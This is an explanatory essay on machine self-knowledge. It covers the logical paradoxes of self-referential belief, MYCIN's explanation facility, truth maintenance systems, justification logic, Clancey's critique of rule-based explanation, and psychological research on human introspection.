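Bolander's own theorem assumes that the agent has perfect introspection, meaning that both positive and negative introspection hold, but it assumes neither accuracy nor trust. The agent may be wrong about everything except arithmetic, and may suspect that it is. Suppose it believes δ. It also believes that δ implies ¬K(δ), so it believes that it does not believe δ. By positive introspection, it believes that it does believe δ. The agent never has contradictory beliefs, so it cannot believe δ. By negative introspection, it then believes that it does not believe δ. But it also believes that ¬K(δ) implies δ, so it believes δ, which is a contradiction.

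Moore's ideal agent has the same powers of introspection. Its definition is consistent because L is an operator, for which arithmetic does not supply a δ. The agent can still fail to have a consistent set of beliefs if a designer gives it the premise p ↔ ¬Lp, because no set then satisfies Moore's equation. If the set contains p, nothing supports p, and if it omits p, the premise implies p.

### What each remedy gives up

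Montague concluded that necessity and similar notions should be operators, and Grim (1993) quotes both him and the philosopher Hilary Putnam to this effect. With K as an operator, the robot can state "I know that I do not know the striped block to be on the floor", but not "Some of my beliefs are false". Most researchers in knowledge representation accepted this limit. Grim disputes that it secures consistency, and so did Donald Perlis in *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), who argued that modal logics, which use operators, are on "no firmer ground" than predicate logics once they have the same means of self-reference. On this view, operators avoid contradiction because so little can be said with them.

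In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept K as a predicate and instead restricted the principles in the table to what they called regular sentences, in which K always applies to a particular regular sentence and never to a variable. The sentence δ stays in the language, but the agent may not apply the principles to it. This restriction makes the combinations in Montague's and Thomason's theorems consistent. The robot can reason about "I do not know whether the striped block is on the floor". It can write down "Bill knows something that I do not", but the principles do not cover that sentence. Bolander objects that every regular sentence has a counterpart in the operator language, so a designer who is content with regular sentences could have used operators from the start.

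In *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes*, Morreau and Kraus (1998) extended the safe set to some sentences that generalise over beliefs. They added special variables for sentences and a symbol for truth. Instead of applying the belief predicate directly to a sentence X, they had the agent believe that X is true. A system can then reason about "I say only what I believe to be true". The usual form of δ, in which K applies directly to an ordinary variable, is still outside the set. Bolander finds the notation cumbersome, and he thinks the theorem is weaker than it looks because its axioms allow the special variables to range over no sentences at all. Every claim about all of the system's utterances is then trivially true, and consistency follows almost at once from the earlier result. He grants that Morreau and Kraus did not intend this reading and that the model in their proof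 does not use it.

Bolander's remedy is to identify the sentences that refer to themselves and exclude as few others as possible. He draws a graph with a point for every sentence and an arrow from each sentence to those on which its truth directly depends. Arrows run from "not φ" to φ, from "φ and ψ" to both parts, from K(φ) to φ, and from "for every x" to each instance. A sentence refers to itself if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. Any such path must include an arrow for K, because every other arrow leads to a sentence with fewer logical symbols, whereas the φ in K(φ) can have any number of them. If φ is a general sentence about what the agent knows, one of its instances can contain K(φ), so the arrows form a loop.

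If no path in the graph goes on for ever, Bolander can assign truth values to all the sentences consistently. Some arrows turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the robot wants to state that it knows no plain fact about the striped block, where a plain fact is a sentence such as On(striped, floor) or its negation:

∀x((About(x, striped) ∧ Plain(x)) → ¬K(x))

This sentence is not a plain fact, and that is provable in arithmetic. So when x is the sentence itself, the "if" part of the conditional is false, which makes the conditional true whatever the robot knows. Bolander can therefore delete the graph's arrow from this instance to K(x), which removes the loop.

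The first version of the restriction to plain facts excluded only sentences containing K. That still allowed "The striped block is on the floor or it is not", which mentions the block and which the robot knows because it is a truth of logic. So the robot's claim to know nothing about the block still led to a contradiction.

Bolander's main theorem covers every sentence that generalises over the agent's beliefs, provided that a condition first limits the generalisation to regular sentences. All the principles in the table are then consistent together. The robot can reason about "I have no contradictory regular beliefs" but not about "I have no contradictory beliefs". Bolander thinks the narrower claim will often be enough. He also reports that the theorem fails if the condition uses the next larger class he studied instead of regular sentences. The logician Vann McGee showed that some sets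 of safe instances cannot be enlarged without contradiction, but that no algorithm can generate the axioms for such a set, so a designer has to settle for a set that is large enough for the job.

Other remedies keep the full range of sentences but weaken the link between knowledge and truth. Gorbow adds a truth predicate T and states the principle as ∀s(K(s) → T(s)), "everything the agent knows is true". His system is consistent and still allows the step from a proof of φ to K(φ). The agent can assert the general principle but cannot prove K(δ) → δ, because T(δ) and δ are no longer interchangeable in every context. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) keeps K(δ) → δ as a true description of the agent but weakens the assumption that the agent knows it. Giving up the claim that the agent knows K(δ) → δ is enough to block the original version of the paradox.

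Bolander's restriction is probably the least limiting one for a working robot, since it rules out few sentences that the robot would need. But it does rule out fully general claims about the robot's own beliefs, which a complete self-description would contain.

### How far the limit reaches

The theorems do not prevent a machine from holding a full description of itself. On the web page *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case pictures a transparent-fronted robot that looks in a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, it does not have to contain an endless series of further copies. A program can also produce its own text without a mirror, much as a cell copies itself.

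An idealised machine cannot combine a full description of its own beliefs with certainty that they are true. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's theorem that such a machine cannot know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. If it knew both, it could build a sentence equivalent to "this program never produces this sentence" and derive a contradiction using the knower argument.

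Limited reasoning alone does not protect a program from the paradox, even though the agents in all these theorems are ideal reasoners. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* points out that Kaplan and Montague's proof requires the agent to know only the conclusion of one explicitly given proof, not all the consequences of what it knows. A modest theorem prover can check a proof of a few lines.

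Real programs are safer for other reasons. No program can have complete negative introspection, because it cannot always determine whether its beliefs fail to imply something. A program that treats its beliefs as fallible has no reason to accept the trust principle, which Montague's and Thomason's theorems both need. If K(x) means only that x is now in the program's memory, then δ is true until the program stores it and false afterwards. The stored δ is then an ordinary mistake, which the program can delete.

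So the theorems rule out a single formal theory whose self-description is complete, reliable and certain of its own reliability. They still allow partial introspection, such as a robot's report that it does not know where the striped block is. They have even less bearing on a language model, which can contradict itself without going on to assert every statement. Experiments are needed to find out how often its reports about itself are right.

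### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some people go much further and conclude from results of this kind that no machine can match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose argued for this in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal theory of arithmetic leaves some truth unproved. McCarthy, in his review of the book, presented the dispute as an exchange between a critic of machines and a defender.

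The critic first observes that Gödel's method, applied to whatever axioms a robot uses for arithmetic, yields a sentence that is true if the axioms are sound but that the robot cannot prove from them. The defender replies that a program can carry out Gödel's method too. The robot can apply it to its own axioms to get a stronger system, or to the critic's axioms. The critic then says that the robot can repeat this only up to some limit, even if it continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the whole numbers, and that a person could in principle find the limit by inspecting the robot's program. The defender answers that going that far requires a notation for the ordinals and a proof that the notation puts them in order, which raises the question of which axioms to use for the proof. McCarthy found it implausible that the powers of human thought, outside one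 branch of mathematical logic, should depend on such technicalities.

McCarthy suspected that Penrose's reasoning seemed more powerful than a program's because Penrose used methods that he implicitly denied to programs. One was reasoning about theories in general, which McCarthy thought was no different in principle from reasoning about other objects. The other was nonmonotonic reasoning, such as preferring the simplest explanation. McCarthy's example was the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite sets that mathematicians accept on such informal grounds, without proving it from something more basic.

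This reply concerns the weakest point of the critic's case, the condition "if the axioms are sound". A person who claims to see that the unprovable sentence is true needs a reason to think the axioms are sound. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* reports that Gödel himself allowed that mathematicians could come to know the axioms are sound "subjectively", perhaps through an empirical argument from outside mathematics. If people may rely on evidence that falls short of proof, the critic needs a separate argument that a machine may not, and Gödel's theorem does not supply one. Reinhardt's theorem does not show that people differ from machines either, since it allows that a person is a machine that knows its reasoning is sound but does not know its own program.

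## How can a program give its reasons for what it believes?

A robot that reports KOn(striped, floor), "I know that the striped block is on the floor", gives its user no way to judge whether to believe it. Somebody may have told the robot where the block is, or the robot may have inferred it from a faulty rule. The formula is the same in both cases because K does not record a reason. Programmers were already storing reasons with conclusions in the 1970s. The best-known program that did this, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections and answered when they asked why.

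### MYCIN's rules

Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that questioned a doctor about a patient, worked out which organisms were probably causing an infection, and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team wrote with specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a spherical bacterium.

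The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by their certainty. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, it combines them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.88. In one consultation, the doctor rated *E. coli* at 0.3 as the identity of an organism, and three rules raised the rating to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. MYCIN also rated *Bacteroides* at 0.7 for the same organism. The two ratings add up to more than 1, which the probabilities of rival identities cannot do, so certainty factors are not probabilities.

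MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checks their conditions. If a condition depends on a fact it has not yet established, it makes finding that fact a new goal, and applies further rules or asks the doctor.

A few of MYCIN's rules have conditions about what the program does not know. One applies if it is not known whether an organism needs oxygen and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. The rule then suggests two types of organism that can be slow to appear, each with a certainty factor of 0.5. MYCIN tries such a rule only after all its other rules about oxygen, so "not known" means "not known after trying everything else". This ordering is a practical substitute for assuming that a knowledge base contains everything the program knows.

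### Climbing and descending the history tree

During a consultation, MYCIN builds a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal, stored with the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried. The node also records whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. If checking a rule leads to a new goal, MYCIN places the new goal's node below the node that contains the rule. The path from a question to the top of the tree therefore shows why MYCIN asked the question.

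In the dialogue that Scott and colleagues print, question 15 is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates its interpretation of the question, then answers that the information will help determine the organism's category. It adds that the organism is already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, then by Rule 037 there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

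A second WHY moves the explanation up one level in the tree. MYCIN answers that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity with Rule 003, and that it has already established one of that rule's conditions, that the blood culture came from a sterile source. The command HOW moves down the tree. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. If the doctor asks how it established the Gram stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question, so the doctor can go back to the laboratory report.

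Such a record lets a reader catch mistakes. The history tree that Scott and colleagues print for this example shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, a negative Gram stain. But the doctor had reported a negative stain, so that condition was met. The rule should have failed on its second condition, that the organism is a coccus, because the organism was a rod. The error is probably in the drawing, not the program, but a reader can find it just by comparing the tree with the rule and the dialogue.

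After the consultation, the doctor can also ask about things MYCIN did not do. If the doctor asks why it ruled out *Streptococcus*, MYCIN finds the one rule that could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus* and reports that it never tried the rule because it had already established that the organism was not a coccus. If the doctor asks why it did not use Rule 112, MYCIN answers that the rule would have made its reasoning circular. It was trying to identify the organism, and a series of rules led it to look for the organism's category, which Rule 112 determines from the organism's identity.

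The explanation facility began as a tool for finding programming errors. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW and the history tree. When the project later surveyed 200 physicians, they rated good explanations the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

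MYCIN could translate its rules into English automatically because they were all composed from about 60 building blocks, each with an English template. It generated the sentence a doctor read from the same stored rule it applied, so the two could not easily differ. Its explanations of why it had or had not tried a rule were less reliable. They depended on the workings of the interpreter, the part of the program that selects and runs rules, and MYCIN did not read the interpreter's code. Programmers had built their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines that answered questions. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, MYCIN would still have quoted its rules correctly but could have given a false account of why it skipped one.

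### Taking back an assumption

MYCIN's tree records how the program reached a conclusion. A program that makes assumptions also needs its reasons to work out what to give up when an assumption fails. Jon Doyle, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a component called a truth maintenance system for this purpose. Doyle (1977) presented it in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* as progress towards a computer that can "understand and reason about its own reasoning faculties".

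A truth maintenance system has a node for each belief that a reasoning program might hold. Whenever the program draws a conclusion, it gives the system a justification to store. The system then determines which beliefs the program should hold. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (1978), Doyle calls a node "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. Out does not mean false. If a robot has no information about a striped block, "The block is on the floor" and "The block is not on the floor" are both out.

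A justification consists mainly of two lists of nodes. It is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. A justification with two empty lists is always valid and makes its node a premise. One with nodes only on its in-list represents an ordinary deduction. If the out-list contains any nodes, the belief is an assumption, because it depends partly on the program having no reason to believe something else.

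The lecture slide *An Example of Use of the JTMS* (the J stands for "justification-based") applies this to a program scheduling a meeting. The program assumes the meeting will be on Wednesday because it has no reason to think otherwise, and a rule sets the time at nine o'clock. Suppose it also concludes from the day that it must order lunch for Wednesday. It then discovers that the room is taken on Wednesday at nine and reports a contradiction.

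| Node | In-list | Out-list | When the clash appears | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Wednesday | empty | The meeting is not on Wednesday | in | out |
| The meeting is not on Wednesday | no justification at first; later, the record of the clash | empty | out | in |
| The meeting is at nine | a rule and the facts it needs | empty | in | in |
| Lunch is needed on Wednesday | The meeting is on Wednesday | empty | in | out |
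| Contradiction | The meeting is on Wednesday; the meeting is at nine | empty | in | out |

To repair the clash, the component traces the contradiction's justifications back to their assumptions. The only assumption here is that the meeting is on Wednesday, since the time came from a rule. The component creates a new node, which Doyle calls a "nogood", to record that this assumption leads to a contradiction given the program's other beliefs. It uses the nogood to justify "The meeting is not on Wednesday". That node comes in, so the assumption of Wednesday loses its justification and goes out. The order for lunch and the contradiction also go out, because both have Wednesday on their in-lists, but the time doesn't change.

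If the designer has supplied an ordered list of alternatives, the next day on the list now comes in. Otherwise, the program has to choose another day. The nogood stays in memory so that the program doesn't make the same mistake again. But if someone moves the meeting to the afternoon, "The meeting is at nine" goes out and Wednesday no longer leads to a contradiction. The nogood then loses its support, and Wednesday comes back in along with the order for lunch.

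### Excluding circular reasons

The lists alone do not prevent two beliefs from supporting each other. In Doyle's example, a program believes that x + y = 4 and x = 1, and deduces that y = 3. It then loses its reason for x = 1, but finds an independent reason for y = 3 and uses y = 3 to deduce x = 1 again. If the independent reason fails too, x = 1 and y = 3 each still have a justification with the other on its in-list. A component that only checked the lists would keep both equations in, although nothing outside the circle supports either.

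Doyle therefore requires well-founded support. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, defines it formally. Write a justification as (I, O, c), where I is the in-list, O the out-list and c the node it supports. A set N of believed nodes is legal if it meets two conditions:

- If every node in I is in N and no node in O is in N, then c is in N.
- Every node in N is the end of a finite argument in which each step uses a valid justification whose in-list contains only nodes established earlier in the argument.

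In the algebra example, neither equation can come first in such an argument, so both go out. MYCIN avoided Rule 112 for a similar reason, and Konolige's grounded version of autoepistemic logic also excludes beliefs that have no support but themselves.

The same justifications can allow more than one legal set of beliefs. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, gives a network with three nodes. Node *a* is in if *b* is in, *b* is in unless *c* is, and *c* is in unless *a* is. The program can believe *a* and *b*, or it can believe only *c*. An explanation of why it believes *c* would cite the absence of *a*, but the stored justifications would have supported *a* equally well. The explanation doesn't show how the program settled on one set rather than the other.

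Beck also shows that Doyle's procedure can produce the kind of circular support it should prevent. If the only justification for x is that x is out, no legal set exists, yet the procedure marks x as in and records x as its own support. Doyle had dismissed such loops as programming errors and said that they usually arose when someone confused "out" with "false". His dismissal seems fair for a loop with one node, which is easy to detect. Beck found that longer loops are harder to deal with and that the procedure can run forever on some networks.

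The name "truth maintenance" overstated what the component does, and Doyle writes in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* that he changed it to "reason maintenance" in 1980. The component has no information about what its nodes mean, so the reasoning program has to mark which ones are contradictions. The component ensures that every belief has a recorded reason, but that reason may come from a bad rule.

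The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors objected to recording reasons for beliefs because people seldom remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its original evidence has collapsed. Gärdenfors added that keeping track of reasons takes more effort than it is worth. Doyle replied that a useful program need not think as people do, and that Gärdenfors had not compared this effort with what his own method requires. For ordinary deductions, the time needed to update the beliefs grows at most with the cube of their number, although with assumptions it can grow exponentially. A program that records reasons can also keep a belief after its original reason fails, because a designer can give the belief a second justification that stays valid until someone challenges it directly. Doyle has the stronger argument for programs that have to explain themselves, since a program that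 has discarded its reasons can only reconstruct them.

### Justifications inside the logic

A node in Doyle's system is a label without any grammar, and its justifications are data that the component keeps about it. The logician Sergei Artemov put the justifications into the formulas themselves. In the 1990s he developed a logic of mathematical proofs, which he and others later extended to reasons of all kinds under the name justification logic. Its basic formula is

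t:F

which reads "t justifies F". Here t is a term that can have parts, much as an arithmetical expression does. The central principle, called application, is about combining justifications:

s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)

If s justifies "if F, then G" and t justifies F, then the combination s·t justifies G. Suppose a program has a record t that Australia's national government sits in Canberra. It also has a source s for the rule that if a country's government sits in a city, that city is its capital. Then s·t justifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Anyone who reads s·t can see that the conclusion depends on the rule, and may remember that the rule fails for the Netherlands.

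Designers who want t:F to express knowledge add the principle t:F → F, so that only truths have justifications. That would exclude s, because the rule it supports is false. Without the principle, the logic describes justified beliefs, some of which are false.

A third principle is about justifications of justifications:

t:F → !t:(t:F)

If t justifies F, then !t justifies the statement that t justifies F. One can think of !t as the result of checking t, as when a second mathematician certifies a proof. The corresponding principle for the knowledge operator K is positive introspection, KF → KKF, which omits the justification for either piece of knowledge. Artemov proved that explicit terms can replace the Ks in every theorem of the standard logic that combines positive introspection with the principle that whatever is known is true. In this sense, K is short for "there is a justification for".

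A long-discussed example from philosophy shows what is lost in the shorter form. Henry is driving through a district full of fake barns, none of them red, and stops in front of a real barn that happens to be red. He does not know that it is a barn merely because it looks like one, since a fake would have looked the same. But he does seem to know that it is a red barn, because no fake is red. Any red barn is a barn, so a logic with only K implies that he knows it is a barn, which contradicts the first judgement.

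With explicit justifications, we can keep both judgements. Let u be Henry's general impression of a barn, v his observation of a red barn, and c his grasp of the fact that red barns are barns. Then u and the combined justification c·v both support "That is a barn", but only c·v gives him knowledge, so it is the reason he should give when someone asks how he knows.

Explicit terms also help with the problem of logical omniscience. In justification logic, the claim that a chess beginner knows whether White can force a win requires a term containing an analysis of the game that nobody has. The length of a term roughly measures the work needed to reach its conclusion.

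A term can be broken down only as far as its constants, which stand for justifications that the logic does not analyse further, such as those for its axioms. If c is a constant for an axiom A, then !c justifies c:A, but neither c nor !c explains why A is true. Every MYCIN explanation ended in a similar way, with an answer from the doctor or the number of a rule.

### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was that if a patient is under eight, the doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay asking why this rule was so difficult to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

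MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug binds chemically to developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. Neither fact was in MYCIN. The program could display the rule and report that it had applied it, but it could not explain why the rule was right.

The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected MYCIN's explanations to serve as teaching material, and was surprised by how little they helped students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982 report; journal article 1983), Clancey traced the problem to three kinds of knowledge missing from the rules: support, structure and strategy.

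The support for a rule is whatever makes it correct. Some rules need only a definition, an identifying property or an everyday fact, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Rules about causes need more explanation. For example, MYCIN links steroid treatment to certain bacteria because steroids weaken the immune system, which lets organisms that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. The doctors who supplied the rules believed and followed them, but often could not justify them when asked, or answered slowly and tentatively, so they had not simply forgotten to mention such steps.

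Structure is the classification of diseases, organisms and symptoms. MYCIN had many rules about *E. coli* but no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It also had a rule about patients with very few white blood cells but no term for the condition, leukopenia. A teacher would use general ideas like these to connect a rule to what a student already knows.

A doctor's strategy is the plan for deciding what to find out next. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules hid this strategy in the order of their conditions. Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is evidence for the organisms in the conclusion. The first three make MYCIN settle the general diagnosis before it considers particular bacteria, and the age condition keeps it from asking whether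 a child drinks. MYCIN's explanations present all five as the same kind of condition.

Some of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the correct answer to "Why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" might be that the alcohol rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543.

MYCIN's rules leave out the reasons behind them, which matters most when a doctor should break a rule. A doctor who knows that children are not given tetracycline because it blackens their teeth can still prescribe it when it would cure a life-threatening infection. Clancey also describes an outbreak of meningitis around San Francisco caused by a fungus that patients normally caught only in the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. MYCIN's rules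 could not cover such a case, whereas a doctor who understands how the disease spreads could work out what had happened.

But support has no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept. A false explanation can do this too. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Researchers have discredited this account, but it still helps students remember a correct rule.

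### Three repairs

As a modest first repair, Clancey wrote a program that related the evidence in MYCIN's 40 rules on bacterial meningitis to steps in the usual course of a bacterial infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for Rule 535 was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still has to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

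His larger repair was NEOMYCIN, which he developed with Reed Letsinger. It stores the classification of diseases separately from the strategy for searching it. The strategy consists of rules that mention no particular disease, such as a rule to consider any unusual causes of the current hypothesis after the common ones. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up its unusual causes in the classification and considers each in turn. NEOMYCIN can therefore explain why it is asking a question by showing where the question fits in its plan, which MYCIN could not do.

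The separation created a new difficulty. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that translating NEOMYCIN's general rules into English does not give useful explanations, because a doctor wants to know what the plan means for a particular patient. Clancey acknowledged that some of NEOMYCIN's strategy remained implicit. For example, the order of certain general rules was arbitrary because he had no theory of what it should be. He also compared NEOMYCIN with five other programs and found that none of the six represented the support for its rules.

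William Swartout addressed support more directly in XPLAIN, which he developed at MIT and published in 1983. He gave XPLAIN medical facts and general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer combined them into a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in slightly too large a dose. One of the facts is that too much calcium in the blood makes the heart more prone to a deadly loss of rhythm, and another is that digitalis does the same. One of the principles is to reduce a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that adds to a danger the drug poses.

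XPLAIN kept a record of how it had derived each part of the advice program. If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could trace the record back to the facts about the heart. To explain the tetracycline rule, a system of this kind would need the effect on teeth among its facts and a principle against causing undesirable changes in the body. Someone would still have to supply both, and XPLAIN could not explain why they were true.

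### Whose reasons were they?

In 1975, Clancey labelled his printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993, he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The team had thought it was transferring knowledge from experts to a program and then to users. Clancey now saw that the programmers had helped to create new models of medicine, which a community of doctors might have used, disputed and revised.

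Clancey therefore stopped regarding the support for a rule as objective proof that it was correct. He preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version and why the designers changed it. For example, the age limit in the tetracycline rule is eight years in Clancey's 1982 report and seven in his 1993 recollections. The difference may be a slip of memory, but the effect on teeth does not by itself settle which number belongs in the rule. Someone had to choose one, and a later doctor who wanted to change it would need to know why it was chosen. Clancey still considered structure, strategy and support the right distinctions.

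A defender of MYCIN can accept all this and reply that the trace was a true record of what the program did. When MYCIN answered that it was asking about the hospital in order to apply Rule 037, it was trying to apply Rule 037. If someone had changed the 0.8 in that rule to 0.3, both the program's reasoning and its explanation would have changed. MYCIN's explanations were grounded in this sense, whereas the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be. Clancey did not accuse MYCIN of misreporting its steps, and he credited much of its success to its simple, uniform rules, which let the team build and test the program quickly. On whether MYCIN "knew" its rules, McCarthy's standard allows one to say that it believed them, since this helped people understand and predict it.

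The reply rebuts the charge that MYCIN invented its reasons, but it does not help a doctor decide whether to follow the tetracycline rule. It also applies better to the rules than to the interpreter, which MYCIN could describe only as its programmers had described it.

Adding the missing support can make an explanation a less accurate report of what the program did. Suppose the team had attached a paragraph about teeth to the tetracycline rule, for MYCIN to print on request. Doctors would have learned why the rule was right, but MYCIN would not have used the paragraph to produce its advice, and deleting it would not have changed any recommendation. XPLAIN largely avoids this problem because it used its medical facts to write the advice program. Its justifications accurately record how that program was written, but they don't describe what it did for a particular patient.

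## How does justifying a belief differ from knowing one's own mind?

MYCIN's list of rules was both its argument for a conclusion and a record of how it had reached that conclusion. Clancey found the argument incomplete, but the record was largely accurate. Other systems can give a complete argument for a conclusion without any record of how they reached it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds. The formal statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the files compile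 without errors, the theorem they prove is exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Another checked the whole proof in less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The checks did not require anyone to trust Claude or know how it works. They also do not show how Claude found the proof, since the files would pass whether it got the main idea by analogy with an easier problem, by trying thousands of variants, or by luck. So the proof justifies the theorem to anyone who can run a checker, but it is not a self-report of Claude's reasoning.

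A machine-checked proof also doesn't automatically give people much understanding. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that his machine checks had all passed, and posted a guide to the proof for human readers. Two days after the proof came out, the guide was 265 pages long. It reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses stated in ordinary mathematical terms, but did not prove any of them outright, and it listed what he still had to write up.

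People can also know that they believe something without being able to justify the belief. In 2025, a mathematician could know that she believed the Riemann hypothesis, although no one could prove it. Philosophers disagree about how she knew what she believed, which is a different question from why she believed it.

### How people know what they think

Many philosophers hold that people have privileged access to their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* separates two versions of this claim: that beliefs about one's own mind are especially secure, and that one forms them by a method nobody else can use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the example of hunger. You can know you are hungry without watching what you do, but other people have to go by your behaviour or ask you.

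Few philosophers now think this access is infallible. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she resents her mother, and Kate believes it. One could reply that Kate relied on testimony and that introspection itself would not have misled her. But even Descartes, who thought people could perceive their own sensations clearly, warned that it was very difficult not to read more into them than was there.

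According to inner sense theories, which the philosopher David Armstrong defended, introspection works like perception. One part of the mind scans other parts and represents what it finds. A machine of this kind would need a component that takes the machine's own states as input. A very simple example is the routine that checks whether the capitals program has an entry for Australia. If the routine broke, the program would still print "Canberra" but could no longer report that it had an entry. Researchers can look for this kind of failure as a sign of a separate scanner.

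The British philosopher Gareth Evans thought that people usually find out what they believe by considering the world rather than looking inward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if they had asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne later developed this idea, called the transparency theory, which says that you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. Schubert's retrieval procedure does much the same when it looks for φ and reports "I know that φ" if it succeeds. To follow this method, a machine needs only to answer questions about the world and put "I believe that" in front of the answers. A language model can do this when asked for the capital of Australia, but it cannot find out how it arrived at "Canberra" by thinking about Australia.

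In 1949, Gilbert Ryle denied that self-knowledge was special. He suggested that people know themselves somewhat better than they know others mainly because they are always present to observe their own behaviour. He also argued that direct awareness of a mental state would itself be a mental state, which would require direct awareness in turn, and so on without end. Peter Carruthers has since defended a related view, that people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. A machine that knew itself in this way would need a theory of how minds work and some evidence about its own conduct. For example, a chatbot could reread its answers and conclude that it had been too cautious.

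Singh and colleagues point out that this interpretive kind of introspection is the easier standard to meet. When researchers say a model has "introspective awareness", readers tend to imagine something closer to Armstrong's scanner.

### Sincere reasons that were not the causes

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented evidence that people often do no better than outsiders at explaining their own choices. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings side by side in a shop and asked customers which was the best. Customers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, and said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

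In another experiment, people judged a job applicant from a file and then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson compared these estimates with outsiders' guesses about how such details would influence someone. The two sets of answers were very similar, and often wrong in the same way. The judges were apparently relying on common opinions about what influences people, which they could also have applied to a stranger.

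There is no reason to think the customers were lying. Their explanations were wrong about what caused their choices, but might have justified those choices if the pairs had differed in quality, since better quality is a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

*Self-Knowledge* notes that these experiments examine the unconscious causes of decisions and do not test access to current states. A customer may well have known that the right-hand pair *seemed* better to her while being wrong about why. Wilson conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of responses that come from the conscious self, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases".

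It is hard to establish where human introspection can be trusted. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that we can only check it by comparing its results with each other and with outside evidence such as behaviour, and there is little agreement on how much weight the outside evidence deserves. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because they can read every activation and set some of them before asking the model about itself. They still need to decide what makes a true answer introspective.

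### Guessing a temperature

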